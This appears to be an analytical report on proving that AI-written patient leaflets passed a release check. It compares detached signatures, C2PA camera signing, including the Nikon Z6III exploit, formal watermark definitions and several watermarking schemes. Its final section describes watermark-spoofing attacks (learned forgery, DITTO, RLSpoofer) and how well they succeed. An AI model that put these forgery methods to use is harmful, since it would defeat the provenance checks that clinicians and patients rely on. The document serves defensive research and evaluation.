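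The check itself was cheap. GPT-4.1 classified a 1,000-byte message for about $0.0007, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive of the seven models Xiong and colleagues priced, cost about $0.0045. Verifying the signature would add more to the sender's bill. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and a simple transfer uses 21,000. Xiong and colleagues estimate that verification would add about 263,000, assuming gas rises in proportion to running time. Their formula also adds 4,102 gas for each byte of the message, but the timings it is based on imply only about 18.

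A signature is useful to a hospital because it separates the slow check from the fast verification. A fact check might take 16 seconds and a pharmacist's review an hour, but every later reader could verify the outcome almost instantly.

But USERMOD's signature covers less than the hospital would need. It contains only the hash of the message, with no policy version, verdict or time. Because the operator signs only messages that pass, a builder can infer that a signed message passed, but not which version of the classifier approved it. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier's results may vary between versions. The signature also does not name the sender or recipient, so anyone could copy an approved message and send it to someone else, to whom it might be a threat.

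The design also accepts anything that the builder's software cannot decode as text, even without a signature. This is sensible on Ethereum, where most transactions carry program instructions instead of messages. A hospital should instead reject any file that its software cannot read.

### A separate key for each gate

A provider may run different release checks for different products. Its chatbot might use a quick safety classifier, its medical service might add a pharmacist's review, and its interface for software developers might leave most checks to the customer. If all three products share one watermark key, their texts carry the same kind of mark, and a pharmacist who receives a leaflet cannot tell which checks it went through. The mark would then give no more assurance than the weakest of the three checks.

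The provider could give each gate its own key. This is easy with signatures, because the record can identify the key and the verifier needs to try only that one. With watermarks, the pharmacist may have to test a pasted leaflet against every key in use, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. With 20 keys and a false positive rate of 1% per key, an unmarked leaflet would match at least one key about 18% of the time. At 3 in 100,000 per key, this would happen about 0.06% of the time. The pharmacist could also test only for the medical gate's key.

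Some keys also give more false positives than the theory predicts, because they happen to favour word sequences that are common in ordinary language. To avoid such keys, Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 candidates on unmarked text and kept the one whose results were closest to the theory, then confirmed the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider with a separate watermark key for every gate would have to repeat this work for each key, and again whenever it replaced one.

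Separate keys do not solve the ordering problem. If the provider marks text during generation, it has to choose the key before the first word, so the key shows which gate the draft was going to, not whether it passed. A signing key avoids this problem if the gate uses it only after the draft passes.

The mark's value as proof also depends on who can use the key. A watermark applied during generation requires the key on every server that runs the model, where many engineers and automated jobs may be able to produce marked text. A signing key can stay in one small service that accepts requests only from the gate. If that service signed any hash sent by a program inside the company, the signature would show only that the request came from inside the company. The hospital cannot see how the provider controls access to the key, so it would need an outside audit or secure hardware to confirm those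 controls.

Separate keys also limit the damage from a faulty gate. If the provider learns that its chatbot's gate was faulty, it can withdraw that gate's key without affecting leaflets from the medical gate.

### The Nikon Z6III

A signing process can certify the wrong thing even when its key is secure. In August 2025 Nikon released software for its Z6III camera with a function that attaches signed C2PA records to photographs. The company said the function would help confirm that an image was authentic. Within about a week, Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two of the cameras, had taken a picture on one without enabling the function and used the other's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on it. He later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

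Horshack got the camera to put a genuine signature on image data that had not come from its own sensor. He did not have to break the camera's cryptography to do this, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. His demonstrations show that the signature could not support the conclusion Nikon wanted people to draw from it. Because they were the work of one skilled owner with physical access to the equipment, they do not show how often anyone misused the function.

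Nikon suspended the service in early September and later revoked every certificate it had issued for the service, so honest photographers lost their proof too. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the revocation did not fully work, because the available verification tools did not check by default whether a certificate was still valid. Horshack's pictures kept passing verification until someone turned that check on. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

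Sony's Camera Verify service checks the signature and also whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. News organisations had a trial version from July 2025, before the Nikon case, and Sony opened the service to individual photographers in December 2026.

A gate for leaflets could fail the way the Nikon camera did. Suppose it checks the plain text of the warfarin leaflet, a layout program then inserts a dosing table from a template, and the signing service signs the finished file. The signature would be valid, but the gate would not have checked the table. To avoid this, the gate has to compute the hash from the same bytes it checked, and nothing may change them before release. The hospital's software should look up the gate's key in a current list of valid keys every time, and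 hold the leaflet back if it cannot reach the list.

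## What unforgeable means when edited text must still verify

A watermark for pasted text must survive small edits, unlike a detached signature, and still resist forgery. But an edited leaflet and a forged one are both texts the provider never released, so the provider needs a precise rule for telling them apart.

In a preprint from February 2026, Lin and colleagues give formal definitions that include such a rule. They describe a watermarking scheme as three algorithms:

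1. Gen generates two keys, a secret marking key *sk* and a verification key *vk*.
2. Wat takes *sk* and a prompt *x*, and returns a marked output *y*.
3. Ver takes *vk* and any text *t*, and returns 1 if it accepts *t* as marked or 0 if it does not.

None of these steps involves a release check. The definitions concern only whether a text came from Wat.

### What the forger may know

A scheme can have three security properties, which differ in what the adversary has and what counts as a win.

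| Property | What the adversary has | The adversary wins by producing |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | No keys, no marked outputs and no answers from the detector | Any text that verifies |
| Robustness | Marked outputs for prompts of its choice, and access to the detector | A text that is close to one of those outputs but does not verify |
| Unforgeability | Marked outputs for prompts of its choice, and access to the detector | A text that verifies but is far from all of those outputs |

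A scheme has the property if the adversary's chance of winning is negligible. This is defined in terms of the security parameter λ, a number that sets the length of the keys. As λ grows, the chance must shrink faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or 1 over any other fixed power of λ. For robustness and unforgeability, Lin and colleagues consider only efficient adversaries, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. Texts that would fool the detector may well exist, but nobody should be able to find one in a feasible time.

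Soundness protects people who have never seen marked text, but it's a weaker guarantee now that many people read AI text every day. Suppose a pharmacist reads a dozen marked drafts and then writes a leaflet in her own words. She may pick up phrases that the key made more likely. Her leaflet would then depend on the key, so soundness does not rule out a positive result, even though the leaflet never went through the release checks.

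Unforgeability covers both her case and the dishonest supplier's. The supplier may study all the earlier outputs before choosing each prompt, and may test as many drafts on the detector as it has time for. If it then submits a leaflet that verifies, the leaflet must be close to something it received from the provider.

### Why the rule for ordinary signatures is too strict

For an ordinary digital signature, a forgery is any message that verifies although the signer never signed it. Suppose a provider wanted the same rule for its watermark. Let *Q* be the set of marked outputs that the supplier has received. The strict rule is

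if Ver(*vk*, *t*) = 1, then *t* is in *Q*.

The provider also wants robustness. Let Φ be a closeness rule, which takes two texts and returns 1 if the first still counts as the second. Robustness is then

if Φ(*t*, *y*) = 1 for some *y* in *Q*, then Ver(*vk*, *t*) = 1.

Deleting one comma from an approved leaflet *y* gives a text *t*. Any useful closeness rule counts *t* as close to *y*, so robustness requires the detector to accept it. But *t* is not in *Q*, so under the strict rule it is a forgery and the detector must reject it. Both conditions can hold only if nothing counts as close except the released texts themselves, which removes the robustness.

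According to Lin and colleagues, earlier schemes by Christ and Gunn and by Fairoze and colleagues kept the strict rule. These schemes hide an ordinary signature of one passage in the passage that follows, so changing a single bit of the signed passage makes verification fail.

Lin and colleagues instead relax the definition of a forgery. A text that verifies no longer has to be identical to a released output, only close to one. The two conditions then fit together into one:

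Ver(*vk*, *t*) = 1 if and only if Φ(*t*, *y*) = 1 for some *y* in *Q*.

A text verifies if and only if it is close to an output that the adversary received. The "if" direction is robustness, and the "only if" direction is unforgeability. If Φ accepts only identical texts, this reduces to the strict condition.

### What counts as close

The definition works with any closeness rule that a computer can evaluate efficiently. The one that Lin and colleagues use in their own schemes is based on Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ:

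Ham_δ(*t*, *y*) = 1 if |*t*| = |*y*| and *t* differs from *y* in at most δ|*y*| positions.

Here |*y*| is the length of *y*, and δ is the fraction of positions that may change. With δ at 0.1, a supplier could replace 40 tokens in a 400-token leaflet.

Lin and colleagues count bits rather than tokens, which can make the rule looser than it looks. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs 16 bits per token, so the leaflet is 6,400 bits long, of which 640 may change. Replacing a token changes at most 16 bits, so 40 replacements always fit. If a typical replacement changes only half of a token's bits, about 80 fit. But their schemes divide the text into blocks and apply the limit to each block separately, so a supplier could not use all 640 bit changes on the dosing instructions.

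The full definitions also cover excerpts. Lin and colleagues give the example of a student who copies part of an essay from a model and writes the rest. They want the essay to verify, so they require only that it contain a passage of a set length that is close to a marked output, and they allow any text around that passage.

Accepting any text that contains a long enough watermarked passage is reasonable for detecting copied work but dangerous for a release check. A supplier could take the first 200 tokens of an approved leaflet and add 200 tokens of its own dosing advice. If the required passage is 200 tokens or shorter, the detector must accept the combined text. The provider could require a passage almost as long as the leaflet, but shorter genuine excerpts would no longer verify.

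### One word in a dosage instruction

Suppose the approved warfarin leaflet has 400 tokens, including the sentence "You must not take a double dose." The supplier changes only "not" to "now", which uses one of its 40 permitted changes.

Robustness requires the detector to accept this leaflet because the leaflet is close to a released output. For the same reason, the definition does not count it as a forgery. The scheme has worked as designed, but the pharmacist has a leaflet with a valid mark and an instruction that could cause serious bleeding.

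Deleting "not" gives "You must take a double dose" and makes the leaflet one token shorter than the original. The whole leaflet then fails the Hamming rule, which requires equal lengths, but it can still verify if a long enough passage before or after the deletion is intact. A rule based on edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, would treat the deletion as one of the 40 allowed edits. Lin and colleagues do not yet have a scheme for such a rule, though they believe one is within reach.

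The gate ran the release check *C* on *y*, and the provider knows that *y* passed, but the pharmacist has *t*. The hospital can conclude that *t* would also pass only if the closeness rule permits no edit that changes the verdict. A limit on the number of changed tokens does not guarantee this for any check that depends on single words. The gate also could not check every permitted version in advance, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are more than 10²⁴⁰ of them, nearly all of them nonsense.

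A provider could try a rule for leaflets that allows 10% of ordinary words to change but requires every number, unit, drug name and negation to match exactly. The definition permits this, although somebody would have to build a scheme for it. The rule would catch the change from "not" to "now", but it would miss a change from "Take the tablet with water" to "Take the tablet with wine" unless the protected words also included drinks.

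Another idea is to use a neural network to check whether two texts mean the same thing. According to Lin and colleagues, Fairoze and colleagues tried this for images, using networks to check whether two pictures looked alike. They tested several networks and easily found pairs of pictures that looked different to people but that the networks rated as similar. An attacker could therefore produce a picture unlike any marked one and still have it verify. A network that compared leaflets might be fooled in the same way, and a supplier would have a reason to try.

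Lin and colleagues add a fourth algorithm, Rec, to let the verifier recover the original wording. It takes *vk* and the text and returns the passages of the released output that the text approximately copies. They also define an unforgeable version, in which every recovered passage must be part of an output that the adversary received. The pharmacist could then see that the released leaflet had "not" where this one has "now". She could even use the recovered text instead of the supplier's version, since those are the words the gate checked. However, Rec may return slightly less than the full copied passage, so a warning at the very end of the leaflet might be missing.

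### Who holds the verification key

Robustness and unforgeability each come in a secret-key and a public-key version. In the secret-key version, the supplier can learn only from the provider's answers about the texts it submits. In the public-key version, the supplier also has *vk*, so it can study the key and run the detector itself as often as it likes.

A scheme that is unforgeable in the public-key version is also unforgeable in the secret-key version, because someone with *vk* can compute every answer the provider would have given. The reverse need not hold.

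A public key would let the pharmacist test leaflets herself, but the watermark would be less robust to edits. Lin and colleagues prove that their secret-key scheme tolerates changes to a constant fraction of the bits, always below a quarter. In their public-key scheme, the tolerated fraction falls towards zero as the blocks get longer, and the opening bits of each block must arrive unchanged. These results describe how the schemes behave as keys and blocks grow, so they do not show whether either scheme could tolerate a 10% change to a 400-token leaflet.

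In the basic version of their scheme, unforgeability comes entirely from the signature inside the mark, so it holds against someone who has *vk* even when robustness does not. A provider might therefore reach a useful compromise by publishing the key of the secret-key scheme, giving up only the guarantee that nobody can remove the mark with a few small edits. The hospital could accept that, because a supplier who removes the mark from a good leaflet only gets the leaflet rejected. However, the basic version guarantees only that one block of the text is close to a released block, so the hospital would still have to check the rest.

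### Comparing the detector with a complete record

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, address the same question by imagining a ledger, a complete log of every prompt a model received and every response it gave. The provider can add to this log but never delete from it. A verifier could then check whether a text came from the model by looking it up in the log, without needing a watermark.

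Their "ideal attribution mechanism" makes this precise in three steps:

1. The ledger records each prompt and response.
2. A selection rule decides which strings in the responses count as the provider's.
3. A closeness rule extends this set to edited versions of those strings.

A watermark is "faithful" in their sense if the detector and the ledger give the same answer, except with negligible probability. Faithful marking is a separate property that depends on the provider's conduct. A false positive is a text that the detector accepts and the ledger does not, and a false negative is the opposite. Defined this way, both errors have a definite meaning even for someone who has read a great deal of marked text.

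It also exposed a weakness in existing schemes that hide a code in the text and accept any text close enough to the code. The model introduces some errors when it writes the code into ordinary language, so the designers reserve part of the tolerance for them. Suppose the detector accepts up to 20% changed bits, with 8% reserved for these errors and 12% left for editing. If a user asks the model for random bits, the code goes in without errors. The user can then change 16% of the bits, and the detector will accept a string that the ledger, with its limit of 12%, would reject.

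Where an exact match is impossible, Song and Shahabi suggest stating two ledger rules, one strict and one loose. The detector must accept everything that meets the strict rule and reject everything that fails the loose one. The loose rule matters more for the hospital because it limits what a supplier can get past the detector.

The selection rule matters because users can put text into the ledger. If someone tells a model to copy a page of *The Hobbit*, the page becomes a response, but the provider cannot reasonably claim it. Song and Shahabi therefore want the rule to exclude text that the model was almost certain to produce. A release check would need a different rule. If a supplier had the model copy a human-written leaflet and the copy passed the gate's check, the hospital would want that leaflet to count.

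A rule that selected only outputs that passed would fit the framework for complete leaflets but not for excerpts. For excerpts, the framework requires a decision on each string as soon as the model writes that string's last token, and later tokens cannot change the decision. The rule would have to accept or reject the opening paragraph before the gate had checked the dosing instructions. A pharmacist's review would not fit either, because the selection rule has to be a fixed calculation from the prompt and the text. The provider would have to add the pharmacist's verdict to the ledger as a separate entry.

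Song and Shahabi do not expect providers to keep such a ledger, because it could leak private conversations, some services promise customers that they store nothing, and a public version would need constant updating. A watermark replaces the ledger with a key that the provider fixes at the start. But the objections to a ledger are much weaker for patient leaflets, which are meant for the public and contain no personal data. A provider could publish a signed register of every leaflet that passed, and the hospital's software could find the nearest entry and highlight each word that differs.

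## Watermarks that carry a digital signature

A public register of approved leaflets works only while the provider keeps it online. If the watermark contained a digital signature, the pharmacist could verify a leaflet from its text and a public key. The detector would extract hidden bits from the wording, reassemble the signature and verify it. The hospital would not need to choose a detection threshold, as with a detached signature.

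### Hiding a signature by redrafting

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, built and tested a scheme that hides a signature while the model writes:

1. The model writes an opening block *t* of ℓ characters in the normal way.
2. The program hashes *t* and signs the result, giving σ = Sign(*sk*, H₁(*t*)).
3. It adds some redundant bits to σ, so that the detector can correct a few errors. It then combines the result with a different hash of *t*, giving *c* = H₂(*t*) ⊕ Encode(σ). The symbol ⊕ means that a bit flips wherever the other string has a 1, which makes *c* look random.
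4. The model drafts the next ℓ characters. The program hashes this segment with a third function, H₃, and keeps it only if the hash equals the next β bits of *c*. Otherwise the model drafts the segment again.
5. The program repeats step 4 until the text carries all of *c*.

Suppose ℓ is 16, β is 2 and the leaflet opens with "Taking warfarin ". The next two bits of *c* are 10. The model drafts "at home is safe ", which hashes to 01, so the program discards it. The next draft, "safely at home. ", hashes to 10 and stays in the leaflet.

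This method is called rejection sampling. It hardly changes the model's probabilities if each segment has enough entropy, because the hash then divides the possible drafts almost evenly between the targets, and the targets look random.

The detector does not need the model or any secret. It hashes the opening block, hashes each later segment to read *c*, removes the H₂ mask, corrects any errors and verifies the signature with the public key. The public key includes a random string that goes into all three hashes, so people without the key cannot find the mark.

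Predictable text is a problem here too. If the prompt fixes the wording of the dosing line, every draft of it has the same hash, and the program could go on redrafting forever. Fairoze and colleagues therefore let the program stop redrafting a segment after a set number of attempts and keep the closest draft. They tested a limit of two mismatched segments, which raised the number of hidden bits from 328 to 360. That limit may be too low for a leaflet, because a fixed dosing line of 64 characters fills four segments, and at β = 2 each has only a one in four chance of matching. More than two would fail about 74% of the time.

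### Speed, quality and length

In their main tests, Fairoze and colleagues had the open model Mistral 7B continue news articles. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the quality of 250 continuations from each version of the program on a scale of 0 to 100. The average scores were between 27 and 40 for every version, including the one without a watermark, and individual scores varied widely. They found no significant loss of quality, but scores this inconsistent could hide a small one.

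To measure speed, Fairoze and colleagues generated five texts for each of ten prompts. Their program was slower than unmarked generation but about twice as fast as an earlier secret-key scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. Drafting several candidates in parallel would make it faster. Detection took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the secret-key scheme, but they had given the detector the signature's starting position. Otherwise it would have to try every position, which takes longer as the text grows. They did not measure a detection rate, because the scheme guarantees that an intact signature verifies.

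The text must be long enough to hold the whole signature. A 328-bit signature needs 328/β segments, so the minimum length is ℓ + ℓ × 328/β characters. Each segment takes 2^β drafts on average. With ℓ at 16 and no error correction, the formulas give these figures. Fairoze and colleagues tested only the first two values of β.

| Bits per segment (β) | Average drafts per segment | Minimum text, characters | Characters drafted, including rejected ones |
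|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,264 | 10,496 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,640 | 10,496 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,776 | 14,080 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,328 | 20,992 |

The warfarin leaflet, at about 2,000 characters, is too short to hold the signature at either tested setting. According to the formula, the signature would fit at β = 3 or 4, but the model would need enough freedom in its wording to make every 16 characters, or about three words, match a particular one of 8 or 16 targets. The signature may also need more text than the formula suggests. Fairoze and colleagues report that it took about 1,000 tokens at both β = 1 and β = 2, whereas the formula gives about 1,300 and 660, at four characters per token. In the experiments, the program also prevented the model from ending a text before the signature was complete, and a hospital would not want a medicine leaflet padded for that reason.

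Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) first described the scheme, with 768-bit signatures, in *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. It has since become more compact, but they still list length as one of the two main barriers to its general use. The other is that the mark is easy to remove deliberately.

### What the signature covers

The signature covers only the opening block, which in the example is "Taking warfarin ". The security proof shows that a forged text cannot pass verification unless it shares at least ℓ consecutive characters with a genuine output. At ℓ = 16, that rules out very little, since thousands of harmless and harmful leaflets could begin with the same two words.

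Fairoze and colleagues note that someone could keep a signed opening and replace later segments with text that carries the same bits. To make this harder, they have each hash cover the current segment and all earlier ones, so a forger can no longer replace segments independently. But the proof still guarantees only the stretch that the text shares with the model's original output.

This change also makes the mark fragile. If a nurse corrects one character near the start, every later hash changes and the signature becomes unreadable. A longer document could carry several signatures, and only one would have to survive. The robustness proof requires an unchanged stretch twice as long as one signed unit, or 5,280 characters at β = 2, because a stretch of that length always contains a complete unit.

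A provider could adapt the scheme to a release check by signing a much longer opening block. The gate would sign the hash of the leaflet's body only if the body passed, and the model would then write a closing section to carry the signature. Unlike the simple marked ending considered earlier, this section would not verify if someone attached it to a different leaflet. However, it would need at least 2,624 characters at β = 2, more than doubling the leaflet's length. The closing section's wording would also be unsigned, so the hospital's software would have to show the pharmacist where the signed part ends.

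It is not clear why a provider would hide the signature in an approved leaflet. Hiding makes sense for detecting AI text, because users may want to remove a visible label, but a supplier with an approved leaflet wants to keep the proof. The same 328 bits would fit in a visible code of 55 letters, digits and symbols at the foot of the page, and this code would also survive copying into an email. Like the hidden signature, it would fail after any change to the signed text, but it would work on a leaflet of any length.

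### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some of the bits have changed. Redundancy creates patterns, and patterns in word choice could lower the quality of a text or reveal the watermark. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) presents codes whose output no efficient program can tell from random bits without the decoding key.

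The codes are related to low-density parity-check codes, in which the bits at certain small groups of positions add up to an even number. The decoding key identifies these groups. In unrelated text, about half of the groups have an even sum, while in a codeword many more do. If a group has three bits and each has a 10% chance of changing, an even sum stays even about 76% of the time, so the pattern survives many edits. To find the groups without the key, an outsider would have to solve a version of learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a hidden rule from sums that are sometimes wrong. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard.

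The watermark uses a codeword in place of the random numbers the model would normally use. Suppose the text is a string of bits and the model gives the next bit a probability *p* of being 1. If the next codeword bit is 1, the program raises this probability to *p* + min(*p*, 1 − *p*), and if it is 0, the program lowers it to *p* − min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.5, the new probability is either 1 or 0, so the text copies the codeword bit exactly. When *p* is 0.9, the new probability is 1 or 0.8. These still average 0.9, but the text bit matches the codeword bit only 60% of the time. The code corrects these mismatches as errors, along with any later edits.

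Christ and Gunn's method can detect the mark in long enough text with enough entropy, even after random substitutions at any fixed rate below half and random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. But a dishonest supplier does not edit at random, and Lin and colleagues point out that the guarantee also assumes the editor has seen no earlier marked text. Later codes by Alrabiah and other researchers remove this assumption and tolerate changes to any fixed share of the bits below a quarter, but only for substitutions.

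### Separate tests for origin and exact wording

A codeword can also carry a message, such as a digital signature. In what Christ and Gunn call public attribution, a codeword carries an ordinary signature of the preceding passage.

A detector can then run a decoding test, which checks whether a passage contains a codeword and tolerates edits. It can also run a signature test, which checks whether the decoded signature is valid for the preceding passage and fails if that passage has been edited at all. No single test could do both jobs, because a strict rule against forgery conflicts with robustness to edits.

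If a leaflet were missing one comma from the signed passage, it would still pass the decoding test but fail the signature test. The pharmacist could infer that the text probably came from the provider's model and ask for the original, but she could not treat the decoding test as proof of approval. In one version of the code, the provider can publish the key for writing codewords without making the codewords visible to outsiders. Anyone could then produce text that passes the decoding test.

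### Signing a hash that tolerates edits

Lin and colleagues also hide the signature of each block in the next one, but in their scheme the provider signs a property-preserving hash of the block instead of an ordinary one. With this type of hash, which Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2019, a program can tell whether two blocks are close given only their hashes.

To sign a block *y*, the provider computes the hash *z* = *h*(*y*) and signs it with an ordinary signature, τ = Sign(*sk*, *z*). The robust signature is the pair (*z*, τ), which the model hides in the next block. To verify an edited block *t*, the detector extracts the pair and accepts *t* only if both of these conditions hold:

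- τ is a valid signature of *z*.
- Comparing *z* with *h*(*t*) shows that the signed block and *t* are close.

A forger who invents a new *z* must also forge an ordinary signature. The only alternative is to reuse a genuine pair with a text that is far from the signed block, which requires making the comparison wrongly accept the text as close. By definition, no efficient attacker can do this with a property-preserving hash, even one who knows exactly how the hash works.

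With only two blocks, the guarantee covers just the first. Lin and colleagues extend it by verifying longer texts as a chain. If a text of four blocks passes, the first three must closely match consecutive blocks from a single output, in the same order. A supplier therefore could not assemble those three from different approved leaflets. The last block is never signed, because no text follows it to carry the signature, so a provider would have to keep dosing instructions and warnings out of that block.

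### Recovering the original wording

The signed hash can also show which bits changed. A small example uses a seven-bit block, 1100101, which has 1s at positions 1, 2, 5 and 7. Write those position numbers in binary and add them without carrying:

001 ⊕ 010 ⊕ 101 ⊕ 111 = 001

The provider signs this three-bit sum. Someone then changes the sixth bit, so the block becomes 1100111 and its sum becomes 111. The detector combines the two sums, 001 ⊕ 111 = 110, which is 6 in binary. It then flips the sixth bit back to recover the original block.

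The codes that Lin and colleagues use can correct many changes, but decoding may produce several possible originals. The provider therefore includes an ordinary hash of the block in *z*, and the detector uses the hash to pick the right one.

They also prove that any property-preserving hash for this closeness rule permits recovery, provided the rule allows changes to fewer than half the bits. The detector flips bits of the edited block one after another until the comparison changes from "close" to "far", then undoes the last flip. The block now differs from the original in exactly as many places as the rule allows. The detector then flips each bit on its own. If the block still counts as close, the flip has removed a difference, and if not, it has added one. For a block of 6,400 bits, the procedure needs at most about 12,800 comparisons.

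The detector can do all this without access to the model, the prompt or a register.

### The cost of tolerating edits

The paper by Lin and colleagues consists of definitions and proofs, with no implementation or tests on real text. Their schemes handle only substitutions within a block. They do not say how many words a usable block would need, but their formulas allow a rough estimate.

The hash has to contain enough information to identify the changed bits. If up to a fraction δ of *n* bits may change, it needs at least about *n*H(δ) bits, where

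H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

Suppose a 400-token leaflet is a single block of 6,400 bits and the rule allows 10% of them to change. H(0.1) is about 0.47, so the hash needs at least 3,000 bits. The best known efficient codes need more, and the ordinary signature adds to the total. The next 400 tokens would have to carry all of this, which is at least 7.5 bits per token, while the earlier choice between "doctor", "pharmacist" and "nurse" has only 1.3 bits of entropy.

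Allowing even 1% of the bits to change would require 1.3 bits per token for the hash alone. The mark would use all the freedom in a choice like that one at every step. Encoding tokens in fewer bits would reduce these figures, but a predictable leaflet seems poorly suited to carrying a signature that tolerates much editing.

The provider could instead put the robust signature in a separate record, where space is not a problem. But at 3,000 bits or more, the signature would be about half the size of the leaflet. Attaching the original with an ordinary signature would be simpler and give the pharmacist the same wording to compare.

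### Images

A program can hide data in a finished picture by making small changes to its pixels. This makes pictures better suited to a release check than text, because the gate can check the picture before anyone signs it. But the hidden data changes the picture slightly, so the gate would need to confirm that the marked version also passes.

Lin and colleagues describe an image scheme by Fairoze and other researchers that relies on an embedding model, a network that turns a picture into a short list of numbers. Ideally, two lists would be close if and only if the pictures looked alike. With such a model, the provider could sign the list for each picture, and a detector could compare the signed list with the list for the picture being checked. The watermark would then be both robust and unforgeable.

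The networks that Fairoze and the others tested lack this property, because an attacker can fool them with the mismatched pictures described earlier. The researchers concluded that an image watermark with both properties may be difficult to build.

Lin and colleagues disagree, because a property-preserving hash could replace the network and would resist this attack. But the hashes now available compare pixel values, not what a picture shows. Slightly cropping or shifting a picture can change most of its pixels, while altering a decimal point on a medicine label changes very few. Lin and colleagues also suggest hashing the numbers from which an image model generates a picture, which may be closer to its meaning. They caution that the required hashes rest on a recently proposed assumption and may not be practical. For now, image schemes can securely compare only pixels, not appearance.

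### The text schemes compared

For a short leaflet, none of the text schemes yet offers public verification, useful tolerance of edits and a working program together.

| Scheme | Who can verify | Edits tolerated | Text needed | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairoze and colleagues | Anyone with the public key | Almost none within the stretch that holds the signature | 2,640 characters by the formula, about 1,000 tokens as reported | Working program, tested on open models |
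| Christ and Gunn, signature test | Anyone with the published keys | None in the signed passage, some in the passage that carries the signature | Two passages, with no practical length given | Theory only |
| Lin and colleagues, secret-key version | The provider, on request | Substitutions in a fixed share of each block's bits, below a quarter | At least two blocks, with no practical length given | Theory only |
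| Lin and colleagues, public-key version | Anyone with the public key | Substitutions in a share that shrinks as blocks grow, and none at the start of a block | At least two blocks, with no practical length given | Theory only |

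## Forging a mark and altering marked text

Suppose the release check rejects a supplier's warfarin leaflet because the dose is wrong. The supplier could attempt a learned forgery by studying the provider's marked texts until it can imitate the mark, then rewording the rejected leaflet to carry the imitation. Or it could edit the wrong dose into a leaflet that passed. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing because the harmful edit relies on a genuine mark. Neither attack requires access to the detector, though a supplier with access could use the detector's results to improve a forgery.

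### Learning the key's preferences

People can learn a statistical mark without finding its key because the mark follows the same rule in every text. If the key makes "pharmacist" more likely after "ask your", it does so in everything the provider marks. Someone who compares enough marked text with ordinary text will notice that "pharmacist" follows "ask your" unusually often.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in 2024 that an attacker could learn a mark from a model's outputs. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker builds a table of how often each token follows a given context in marked and unmarked text, then writes with the tokens that follow it more often in marked text.

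Later researchers got much weaker results when they reran this attack on the green-list scheme. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) found that a detector set to a 1% false positive rate accepted between 10% and 42% of the forgeries, depending on the model and the kind of text. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the detector accepted no more than 1%. These figures may understate the danger, because researchers who rerun an attack may not tune it as carefully as its inventors did.

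### DITTO

A model trained on marked text picks up some of the mark, an effect that researchers call radioactivity. An, Park and colleagues used this effect in an attack called DITTO. The attacker collects about 10,000 outputs from the provider's model, trains a small model on them, and measures how the small model's word preferences have changed. The attacker then applies an exaggerated version of that change when generating text. The attacker does not need to know the provider's scheme or see the probabilities from the provider's model.

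They first imitated green-list marks on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. On book reports, a detector set to a 1% false positive rate accepted 70% of the forgeries of the larger model's mark and 75% of its genuine marked texts. For the smaller model, it accepted 99% of the forgeries and 79% of the genuine texts. A forgery can score higher than genuine text because the attacker chooses how strongly to favour the marked words, while a provider has to limit that bias to protect the quality of its text.

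The results for creative writing were less clear. The detector accepted 86% of the forgeries of the smaller model's mark. An, Park and colleagues give two figures for the larger model, 93% in one table and 76% in another. The detector also accepted between 8% and 14% of ordinary unmarked texts, although its threshold should have allowed about 1%. Some of the forgeries may therefore have passed because the detector was too lenient.

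A stricter threshold would stop some of these forgeries but not all. A p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested by chance. The median p-value for the smaller model's book reports was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so at least half of those forgeries would pass even a threshold of one in a billion. The median for the larger model's book reports was 8 × 10⁻⁴, so at least half would fail a threshold of 3 in 100,000.

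DITTO also worked against SynthID-Text in creative writing, but not in book reports. In creative writing, the detector accepted between 84% and 89% of the forgeries, compared with 97% or 98% of genuine marked texts. In book reports, it accepted 13% of the forgeries for one model and 6% for the other, compared with 9% and 7% of unmarked text. The book report results contradict An, Park and colleagues' conclusion that DITTO has a "universal ability" to imitate such marks.

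Quality was measured by perplexity, which is how poorly another model predicts the text. Forged book reports scored 4.2, compared with 3.9 for the larger model's genuine ones, and 2.4, compared with 4.3 for the smaller model's. A low score can mean that a text is fluent or repetitive, and perplexity doesn't measure whether a dose is correct.

### RLSpoofer

DITTO writes a new text from a prompt, but the supplier already has a leaflet and wants to keep what it says. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack suited to this. The attacker trains a small model to reword unmarked text, keeping its meaning, so that it resembles the provider's marked text. The model trains on 100 pairs, each containing an ordinary text and the provider's marked rewrite of it. The attacker never sees the detector or the details of the scheme.

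Huang and colleagues tested six schemes on Llama 3.1 8B, with five small models as attackers and 400 texts of 500 tokens for each scheme. They counted a forgery as successful if the detector accepted it and an automatic similarity score was above 0.7, where 1 means the same meaning.

Against PF, a distortion-free watermarking scheme, an attack using a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 62.0% of the texts, compared with 6.0% for an older attack that used 10,000 examples. Even with a distortion-free scheme, a provider that keeps using one key favours particular words, and an attacker can learn which ones.

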